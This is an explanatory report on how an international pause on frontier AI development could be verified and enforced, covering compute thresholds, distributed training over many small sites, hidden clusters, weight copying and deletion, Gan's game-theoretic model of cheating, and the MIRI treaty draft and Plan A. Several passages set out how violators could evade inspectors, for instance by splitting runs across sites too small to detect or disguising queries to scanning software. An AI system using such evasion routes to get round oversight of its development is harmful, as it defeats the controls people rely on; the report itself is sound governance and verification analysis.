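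Both laws rely on developers to report their own totals. Companies in the EU must estimate the computation before pre-training starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. Self-reported estimates are reasonable for deciding who has to write a risk assessment, but a rival government would want better evidence that a forbidden run had not taken place. California's law does require the state's Department of Technology to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered, as part of recommending whether to update the law's definitions. The first recommendation is due by 1 January 2027, with another every year after that.

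The California Legislature also acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that size is an imperfect guide to danger, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

### Training across many sites

Developers can split a run by location as well as over time. Companies have already trained several frontier models by combining data centres, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Google DeepMind's first Gemini model was one of them, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Power supply gives companies a reason to do this more often. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues, against the common view, that large pre-training runs do not need one continuous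 site, and describes how companies could build near existing power stations with a few hundred megawatts each to spare. Satellites would easily find sites of that size, so the main lesson for drafters is not to set limits per building.

Training over the ordinary internet is more worrying for inspectors because the sites can be much smaller. Chips in a data centre exchange corrections to the weights at every step, over links roughly a thousand times faster than a good internet connection. Covenant-72B's developers coped with slower connections by exchanging less data, less often. Each contributor had a full copy of the model and at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are newer and faster than H100s. The contributors trained separately for 20 minutes, calculated how much their weights had changed, and sent a summary of the largest changes, compressed by a factor of more than 146. They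 then downloaded one another's summaries and applied the average. Each exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time on training.

The run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and in March 2026 Lidin and colleagues called it the largest of its kind. The model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. The first result is impressive for a run over the internet, but Llama 2 is an older model, released in 2023.

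Because anyone could join, the organisers had to check for careless or copied work. On average, 24 contributors submitted results in each round, and the organisers used those of only 17. Almost a third of the submissions went unused, a larger loss than the time spent on communication. A government with several secret sites could trust its own staff and avoid most of this waste.

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, a smaller model from July 2026, on more ordinary equipment. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most with consumer graphics chips, and machines left the run 607 times. The training used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. For the same computing power, they processed 63% as much text as a conventional H100 cluster would have. They divided the model into seven parts and each contributor held only one, so an inspector who seized a contributor's machine would have found only a fragment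 of the model.

These runs are still far smaller than those of the leading companies. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation of xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found the same thousandfold gap for earlier internet-trained models, and warned that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on it.

Adding more contributors would not be enough to close the gap. A 10^26 run needs about 200 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, which would take about 3,500 contributors of the same size working for the same time. Judging by Covenant-72B's compression settings, each contributor's summary was about two gigabytes. If each contributor had to download all the others' summaries, it would receive about seven terabytes every 20 minutes. The organisers would need to combine the summaries along the way, or use fewer and larger sites.

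A government would probably choose larger sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let clusters of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Twenty clusters of 5,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at full efficiency, or 46 days at Pluralis-8B's 63%. Each cluster's chips would draw about five megawatts, and probably less than ten with cooling, so satellites might not detect any of the clusters. Nobody has publicly shown that distributed training works at this scale. Still, Scher and Thiergart are right that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because anyone who breaks an agreement has a reason to accept the inefficiency.

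### Experiments that need eight chips

Developers could obey a limit on training runs and still look for better training methods, which would let them build stronger models once the pause ended. Much of this work looks more like a laboratory experiment than a weapons test. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, or with around 10^21 FLOP in total.

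At the speed used for training runs, eight H100s would finish an experiment of that size in

10^21 / (8 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 310,000 seconds, or about 3.6 days

A 10^26 run uses as much computation as 100,000 of these experiments. At a typical rental price of $2 per chip-hour, one experiment costs about $1,400.

Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips, and the world has enough AI chips for about 2.5 million such clusters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that even OpenAI, the best-known AI company, used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Small AI experiments have contributed a good deal to new models, whereas the hydronuclear experiments of 1960, which outsiders also could not detect, contributed almost nothing to new weapon designs.

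Barnett's result does not mean that eight chips are enough to reach the frontier. It covers successful innovations that developers described publicly, and companies keep many of their newest methods secret. The other half of the innovations needed more computation. Scher also cites Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who say many ideas that work well in small experiments do poorly in large ones, so researchers need bigger tests to find out which are worth using. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Researchers limited to eight chips could collect promising ideas but would often have to guess which would work at larger scale.

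Companies' spending suggests they take this problem seriously. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
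| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. These percentages are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost to rent, and a single video model accounts for about 40% of their estimate for MiniMax's final runs. The percentages are also shares of spending rather than computation. Chips probably sit idle more often during research than during final runs, so experiments may account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

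OpenAI's other research and development cost about $4.5 billion in 2024, enough for more than three million of the $1,400 experiments. Scher estimates that the frontier AI companies have thousands of technical staff combined, so OpenAI's researchers can hardly have designed that many. Much of the money must have gone to larger experiments or other heavy computing. A limit well below the size of a final run would therefore restrict a lot of research, even if it allowed the smallest experiments.

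A limit set at the size of a final training run would directly stop only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing. It could speed up some research at first, because the chips reserved for the next large run would be free for experiments. Over time, companies might cut their research budgets if they could not use the results in a product. How much they cut would depend on whether they expected the pause to end soon.

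Other companies can also learn from research without repeating it. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, so the evidence is weak. Still, companies with little computing power stay surprisingly close to the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. A method that one laboratory discovers during a pause could therefore help many others when training resumes, much as publishing how a virus was altered helps other laboratories.

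### Checking what researchers do

Scher does not say exactly which research governments should ban. Methods for training across many small sites are a likely candidate because they would undermine monitoring of large runs. The paper lists 28 possible ways to verify a ban or otherwise make it more credible.

Eight of them concern secret projects. For example, governments could reward whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find a secret project.

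Another 12 apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. Auditors could work permanently inside them, as nuclear inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor would have a harder job than a nuclear inspector, because a forbidden experiment might differ from a permitted one by only a few lines of code. Scher therefore also suggests that an AI system could read the company's code and alert inspectors only to possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure the company showed the system all the relevant code.

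Five more would control how people use chips that inspectors already know about. Software could scan users' questions to AI models, and the models' answers, for signs of forbidden research. But users might disguise their questions, and inference needs so few chips that the scanning would have to cover nearly every cluster.

The remaining three aim to stop dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading. One possible rule would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data, so that the model would be less able to do AI research by itself. Governments would also have to test the model, but Scher concedes that no current test can establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

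A ban could discourage research even if inspectors missed many violations. Most companies obey the law, investors avoid illegal projects, and scientists who broke the ban would risk prison and their reputations. Scher estimates informally that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

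The difference would be large if Scher is right. If progress is proportional to effort, 10% of the effort would make algorithms about 12% more efficient each year, and cutting the chips required for a given model tenfold would take about 21 years instead of two. Parshall forecasts much faster progress under a treaty, at 50% a year, which corresponds to 37% of today's effort. There is little evidence for either forecast. Progress may also fall by less than effort does if the people who continue are the most able or determined.

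Scher's estimate is hardest to defend if AI systems take over the research. Perhaps only a few tens of thousands of people can now advance frontier AI, and any of them might refuse to join a secret project or might report it. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. A violator could then replace a research team with copies of a capable model, and would need only the model's weights and some chips that inspectors had not found.

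## What an AI pause leaves in place

A developer that obeys an AI pause keeps its chips, staff and methods, so it can easily restart the halted work. The chips and methods will probably improve while it waits, so it may restart from a stronger position than before. Violations are hard to undo because a developer caught after a forbidden training run still has the model's weights.

### Copying and deleting weights

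A nuclear test gives weapon designers measurements, but they still need uranium or plutonium and a factory to build a usable weapon, and every further weapon takes more material. A training run produces the finished model, and further copies cost almost nothing. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could send it abroad in about 13 minutes.

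A pause that stops a training run halfway still leaves the latest checkpoint, which is usually a working model somewhat weaker than the one the developer was aiming for. Training can later resume from it on other chips.

Running a hidden copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the trillion-weight model, and two ordinary servers contain 16. Nobody has a reliable way to find clusters that small. But such a cluster could run only a limited number of copies at once, so a violator who wanted thousands of copies working as researchers would need many more chips. Late detection is therefore still useful, because inspectors can look for those chips even if they never find the file.

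Specialists in data protection face a similar problem with models that may reveal personal information. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) treats sharing a model's weights as a release that nobody can withdraw, even if the developer shared them with only one known partner. Anyone who has the weights can query the model without limit and examine its internals, whereas a company that only answers queries keeps the weights to itself. Any assessment of released weights has to rely on evidence gathered before the release.

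In an AI pause, inspectors could therefore verify that weights had been deleted only if they had been watching the site since before the weights existed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes most of what they would need. The data centre would have no uncontrolled connection to the outside, network taps would record its traffic, and physical monitoring would guard against anyone carrying out a drive. The owner would keep the records and give inspectors only signed hashes of them. Inspectors could later demand particular records and use the hashes to check that nobody had altered them.

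If a forbidden run took place in such a data centre, inspectors could confirm that no copy of the model's weights had left and then watch the owner wipe every chip and drive. They could test the wipe by filling each device with random data and reading it all back. A device that returned all the data would have no room left for the weights.

That test works only on devices the inspectors know about. If they discover a run at a secret site after it has finished, they have no record of what left the building, and the owner has to prove that no other copy exists. Harack and colleagues list this "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the main challenges of checking AI agreements. Inspectors could disprove the owner's claim by finding one hidden drive with a copy on it, but they couldn't confirm the claim however many empty drives they checked. They could keep a hash of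 the weights to recognize the model if it turned up again, but a little extra training would change the hash.

Controlling where the model can run may be more practical. The system with network taps could also restrict monitored chips to approved models, so an illicit copy could run only on chips that inspectors had not found. The violator would keep the weights but have trouble using them on a large scale.

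Scher and Thiergart consider another remedy, unlearning, in which the developer trains a finished model further to remove dangerous knowledge. Inspectors could check that this had been done by repeating part of the computation. Scher and Thiergart call current techniques insufficient, expect the method to take one to five years to develop, and warn that it may never work for advanced models. Further training might also bring the knowledge back. Unlearning changes only the copy that the developer hands over, so an untouched copy would remain available to whoever had it, as the H5N1 results did after they were published in 2012.

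### Restarting after a pause

A developer that lawfully stops mid-run can continue from its last checkpoint, as it would after an equipment failure. With the cluster intact, restarting should take days rather than months. If the company had used the chips to serve customers during the pause, it would have to move that work elsewhere or turn some customers away.

AI engineers would also stay in practice during a pause on large training runs, because they would still do small runs, fine-tune existing models and keep huge clusters working. During the nuclear moratorium, by contrast, much of the testing staff at Los Alamos moved to other work. The engineers would lose some experience with problems specific to the largest runs, but much less than a weapons laboratory loses when it cannot test at all.

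After a long pause, a developer probably wouldn't resume training from its old checkpoint. It would have more chips and better methods, and might well get a stronger model by starting again. How much stronger would depend on what kept growing while large training runs were stopped.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI cannot yet distinguish a lasting slowdown from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock of computing power has grown at a similar rate. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year, while the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold.

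At 2.6-fold a year, the stock would grow almost sevenfold during a two-year pause. A company that kept the same share of the world's chips could then complete a training run that now takes six weeks in about six days, or one almost seven times as large in six weeks.

A pause might reduce chip sales, since companies would no longer need chips for their largest training runs. But much of the demand would remain, because companies would still need chips to serve customers, and many users of AI chips are outside the leading laboratories.

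The cost of using AI also falls. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

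This is the cost of running models, not training them. The two OpenAI models are different, so some of the savings came from new training, which a pause might prevent. Small runs and distillation would still be legal, so developers could keep making cheaper models that match the best existing ones, though probably more slowly. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. During a pause, models would reach fewer new levels of performance, so more of the savings would come at the slower rate. Even at 4.7-fold a year, a hidden cluster could do far more work at the end of a pause than at the beginning.

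### Gan's model of a pause between rivals

Growing computing capacity also affects whether a pause can hold. Suppose two rival countries have stopped developing AI and one of them secretly resumes. The other has to find out and restart before it loses its position. More chips shorten the time it has to do this, which is called the response window.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this situation mathematically. A leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The pause freezes the leader at 0 and the follower at −0.058.

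If the follower secretly resumes, its progress each month is

progress = own research + 0.106 × gap

The last term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower, which closes 10.6% of the gap each month. At the start, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. But it weakens as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn from the leader, and the follower has to do the last stretch mostly by itself. If its own research proceeded at a constant speed, it would catch up in

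catch-up time = ln(1 + 0.106 × initial gap / own research) / 0.106

With an initial gap of 0.058 and the follower's own research at 0.0014 a month, this gives a catch-up time of about 16 months. In the full model, the follower's research speeds up as the follower gets more chips and better AI, and the catch-up time is 12 months, still twice the six-month lead.

Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, even during a pause, and that research speed grows with the square root of capacity, doubling every year. A follower that starts cheating later is therefore just as far behind but progresses faster. It would catch up in 8.61 months if it started 12 months into the pause, and in 5.74 months if it started after 24. An observer who looked only at the two countries' AI systems during the pause would see no change in the leader's advantage.

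The next part of the model concerns what each government wants. Gan gives each of them a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival does not answer in time, 1.0 for an open race, and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. Cheating is tempting because 3.2 is more than 2.5, but a cheat who is caught in time ends up in a race and gets only 1.0. A simple calculation shows how likely detection has to be. If p is the chance of being caught within the response window, cheating does not pay when

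1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32%.

Inspectors therefore do not need to catch most cheats, but they must work faster as the window shrinks. Gan measures monitoring by the average time inspectors would take to find a secret programme, and assumes that each country's monitoring costs double when that time halves. Keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. At the assumed cost of monitoring, that gain justifies a system that takes 18 months on average, but not a faster one.

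| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Average time to detection needed to deter cheating (months) | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31.3 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 26.8 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 18.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15.0 | No |

Both governments are better off keeping the pause and paying for enough monitoring until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth to either side.

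The result depends a good deal on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would hold until month 31.8, when so little of the planned 36 months would remain that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. If it cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree to pause. Slow decisions matter too, since a government that needed two months to restart its programme could rely on the pause only until month 10.9.

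Shared safety research would also prolong the pause, if the agreement required the follower to do as much of it as the leader and inspectors could confirm this. Gan calculates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during and after a mutual pause by about a third. The pause would then be more valuable compared with cheating, and both countries would pay for more monitoring, so it would hold until month 25.5. The extra inspections would cancel the benefit if they raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

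### How far to trust the dates

Almost none of these inputs were measured. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and took the six-month lead, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18 months of full-speed development from scenarios by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Those choices determine the strength of diffusion. Gan also assumed a fixed 12-month response time for the follower if the leader cheats. If that time also shrinks as capacity grows, the pause may hold only until month 12.4.

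The assumed growth in computing capacity can at least be compared with data. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth each year, but Li found 2.6-fold growth in the latest year, and Epoch AI puts the yearly average since 2022 at about 3.3-fold. Slower growth would give the countries more time. Gan provides a formula for two equally advanced countries, in which a cheat needs a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage. Their pause holds until month 12.4 with fourfold growth, and until about month 17 with Li's figure.

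Other changes shorten the window. If the follower has as much computing capacity as the leader and relies on its own research, it can close a six-month lead in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost of monitoring the two countries have no basis for a pause. Gan also assumes that both countries stop all capability research. If they paused only large training runs, researchers could keep finding better algorithms, which would probably shorten the window further.

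The standard for deterrence is also lenient. With a 32% chance of detection, a government that cheated would succeed about two times in three. A government that feared losing everything if the other side cheated successfully would want much better odds. To limit a cheat's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to find a secret programme in about five months on average, more than three times as fast as either country would pay for.

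The gain from cheating successfully is itself an assumption. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Cheating is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country can use its better AI to weaken its rival. The general point that a fixed lead provides less time as chips accumulate is much more secure than any of the dates.

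### The sudden-jump objection

Opponents of an AI pause argued in 2023 that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended, because computer chips would keep improving in the meantime. Chip performance at a given price had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty, and developers could use all of that improvement at once. Critics call this unused improvement a hardware overhang. Researchers make AI safer by building a system, finding its faults and correcting them before they build a stronger one. A sudden jump would be dangerous because it would skip many of those steps.

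Recent figures strengthen the objection. At 2.6-fold a year, the world's stock of AI computing would grow 16-fold in less than three years, because companies are buying more chips as well as better ones. The restart could be abrupt. In Gan's model, the leader reaches the top of the scale 3.6 months after a 36-month pause, compared with 18 months for the same progress without a pause. If computing grows 2.6-fold a year, the same calculation gives between five and six months.

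A pause could make the growth of training runs more sudden but smaller overall. At their recent rate of growth, the largest training runs would be 25 times larger after two years without a pause. A company that emerged from a two-year pause with its old share of the world's chips could do a run about seven times larger than before. It would be less advanced than if it had never stopped, unless it devoted a much larger share of its chips to the run, but it would make that sevenfold increase in weeks instead of years.

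One reply is to limit chips as well as training runs. The notes to *Article VII*, part of a proposed treaty on superintelligence, describe two ways to prevent large-scale training, which are to make sure that nobody has the necessary hardware or to monitor how people use it. Some proposed agreements do both. If the stock of chips stopped growing, Gan's response window would stay at 12 months and development after the pause would again take 18 months. But there would be fewer chips for medicine, business and other uses of AI, so governments would find this harder to accept than a limit on training alone. Algorithms could also keep improving under a limit on chips. If they became three times as efficient each year, they would be nine times as efficient by the end of a two-year pause.

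Governments could also end the pause gradually. If they let the largest permitted training run double every three months, developers would need a little over eight months to make use of a sevenfold increase in chips, and could stop if a new model turned out to be dangerous. The critics of 2023 doubted that politicians would manage such a gradual end, since a pause might end because the government changed or a country outside it was catching up. The Soviet Union's abrupt return to nuclear testing in 1961 gives some support to their view. Even with a gradual end, developers would scale up their training runs faster during those eight months than they would have without a pause.

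The most important reply is that people can use the time to make AI safer. In Gan's model, each year of safety research cuts the danger from every later system by 64%. A 12-month mutual pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause to 7%. But the 7% figure assumes that the first country to reach the top of the scale can end the danger from its rival's AI. If it cannot, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%.

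These numbers do not refute the objection, because Gan's assumptions leave out what the critics fear. Gan assumes that the danger of building each stronger system depends on how much more capable it is and how much safety research came before it, but not on how quickly developers take the step. Under these assumptions, a jump that takes four months is more dangerous than the same progress over 18 months only because researchers have less time to learn along the way.

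The critics also doubted that much safety research was possible during a pause. A pause in 2023 would have confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, and the critics pointed out that safety research before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 had consisted largely of theory and toy experiments. That comparison is much weaker now, because researchers limited to the models of late 2026 would have systems far more capable than GPT-4, with plenty of faults to study. But they could not observe faults that appear only in stronger systems, and they might spend years on theories that the next model would have disproved. Gan assumes that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge whatever models the researchers have, which the critics dispute.

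## What proposed AI agreements would halt

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, but the leading developers carried on training. The letter did not specify how to measure power. If it meant ability, developers could not know whether the request covered a model until they had trained it. Influenza researchers had a similar problem in 2012, when they had to guess which experiments would make a virus spread more easily. Only OpenAI could apply a limit based on computation, because it had not published the amount used to train GPT-4.

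In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, just as nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so a ban on it alone would still allow every step towards it. More detailed proposals specify which of those steps to forbid.

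### A limit on training runs

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full treaty text in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and it might last for decades. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, places three compute thresholds at the heart of the proposal:

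- Nobody may do a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP in a run that further trains a model from before the agreement.
- Anyone planning a run of more than 10^22 FLOP must report it first and hand over the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the data centre, must approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.

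These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 500 times the training limit. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train successors of the same size. The limit on further training is at the bottom of Epoch AI's estimated range for the compute OpenAI used to turn GPT-4o into its first reasoning models, so it would probably block most improvements of that kind.

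Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Inspectors also could not use their definition of superintelligence, which is an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended, whereas they would under a rule against research "with the goal" of making mirror bacteria.

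The definitions contain no rule for adding up successive runs. On a plain reading, a developer could train an existing model 11 times with just under 10^22 FLOP each time and exceed 10^23 in total without having to file a report. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s could do this in about 80 days.

### Why the draft also covers chips and research

Inspectors can't easily enforce a limit on training runs unless they know where the chips are. Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Chips in separate buildings would count as one group if they had a fast enough connection or worked together on the same task. Governments would have 120 days to register these groups and would update the register every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would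 stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction.

The limits on training determine the size of the largest unregistered cluster allowed, 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster, working at half its rated speed in a low-precision format, would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins.

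Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find sites with 1,000 chips, and think that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Like the zero-yield test ban, the draft agreement forbids activities well below the scale that inspectors can detect.

If inspectors could not tell what registered chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, which would give owners a strong reason to help with verification. Under the 1958 moratorium, by contrast, a country lost nothing if it failed to explain a tremor on its territory.

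Limits on runs and chips would still lose their effect over time, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could legally train a model in under six years' time that matches one requiring 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, because it would take less than 10^24. A single discovery can bring that date forward. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of these savings at once. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations and doubts that caps on compute alone would be enough. But among the innovations that used significant resources, the computation required doubled every year, so a fixed cap might block more of them in future than it would have in the past.

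The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI. A ban on research alone would fail too, since companies could build stronger models by using known methods on a larger scale. The draft also restricts work on training across scattered sites and on more efficient chips, because either would make hidden training harder to find. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. If a new method made the limits too loose, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which both leading governments would have to agree.

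The largest gap is the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues warned that checking what models are used for would be much harder than checking that nobody is training new ones. They also wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much towards building superintelligence, but that judgement soon became outdated. By July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies were writing that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research. If existing models can do restricted research, inspectors have to look at the models' answers as well as the training runs.

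Under the draft, a country could also withdraw openly and start training at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to keep both so that people could continue using AI. To stop a country that withdraws, they rely on sanctions and, as a last resort, more forceful disruption.

### Plan A

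The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenarios Gan used, published a proposal called Plan A in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is meant to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the project's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the plan, describes an agreement under which the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both countries can audit. After an initial halt, companies would train stronger models from the early 2030s, up to a capability ceiling that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the most gifted humans and spend years using those models to study how to make superintelligence safe.

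Plan A therefore forbids capability above a ceiling that changes over time. Scher and colleagues rejected this kind of limit as impossible to apply before training. It is more workable under Plan A because the models stay in guarded data centres, with outside connections so slow that copying the weights would take decades. If a model exceeded the ceiling, inspectors could test it and its owner could delete it before any copy got out. Inspectors would need good capability tests as well as good data-centre security.

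The project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, based on Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million. If each performed like an H100 and they all worked together, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about ten days. The project nevertheless estimates that a secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, argues that such a programme could not keep pace with the open projects. The ceiling rises mainly because a hidden programme has more time to catch up the longer everyone else stands still, and because treaties tend to collapse eventually.

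A decade seems optimistic, because Plan A would make companies publish their research, and a secret programme could read it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might find and publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to require security clearance for AI researchers and impose criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. One of the plan's authors replied that such rules would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew an efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

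Supporters of Plan A and of the MIRI draft disagree mainly about whether a small hidden programme is more dangerous than large supervised ones. The AI Futures Project takes a long, complete halt seriously as an alternative and says it might be better.

### Slowing American companies first

Plan A begins with an international agreement, but domestic rules could come sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down. They offer four tentative options, with the second and third as alternatives to each other.

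| What the government requires | What auditors check | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Companies stop improving their most capable models, for instance by using all their chips to serve customers | That no chips are training or doing research | Ideas that researchers develop without chips |
| Companies use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | How each company divides its computing, and whether it publishes the code and results | The remaining 5%, and customers' own AI research |
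| Companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models the researchers use | Training of new models, and research by people |
| Companies keep the risk they create below a limit, for instance a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | Independent assessments of each company's risk | Dangers that the assessors miss |

Under the 25% rule for safety research, auditors would check only that the company had published the research, because they would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models stronger. Publishing helps competitors, so a company would have little reason to do its most valuable work under this rule. The biologists at Asilomar made a similar exchange in 1975, when they replaced a ban on certain experiments with conditions that could partly be seen in the laboratory building.

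A percentage limit also weakens as a company grows. OpenAI used an estimated half of its computing for research and development in 2025, so cutting the unrestricted part to 5% of the total would be a tenfold reduction. But if the company's total computing grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's has recently, 5% would equal the original amount in about two and a half years. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure the models' abilities and adjust the percentages.

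The risk limit would be the most flexible, since a company could go faster if it had good evidence of safety. But a limit of 1% a month, the example given, would allow a single company about 11% risk over a year. Regulators would also have to trust numbers that nobody can measure directly, and Lifland and colleagues concede that a hostile or incompetent government could misuse them.

Lifland and colleagues expect American rules to slow Chinese companies too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advanced methods to steal. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about the United States acting alone, and estimate that an American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

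### Declaring runs in advance

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size before it started, and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would ban only undeclared runs. It would not slow AI development in either country, but neither would have to prepare for a sudden advance that it had not seen coming.

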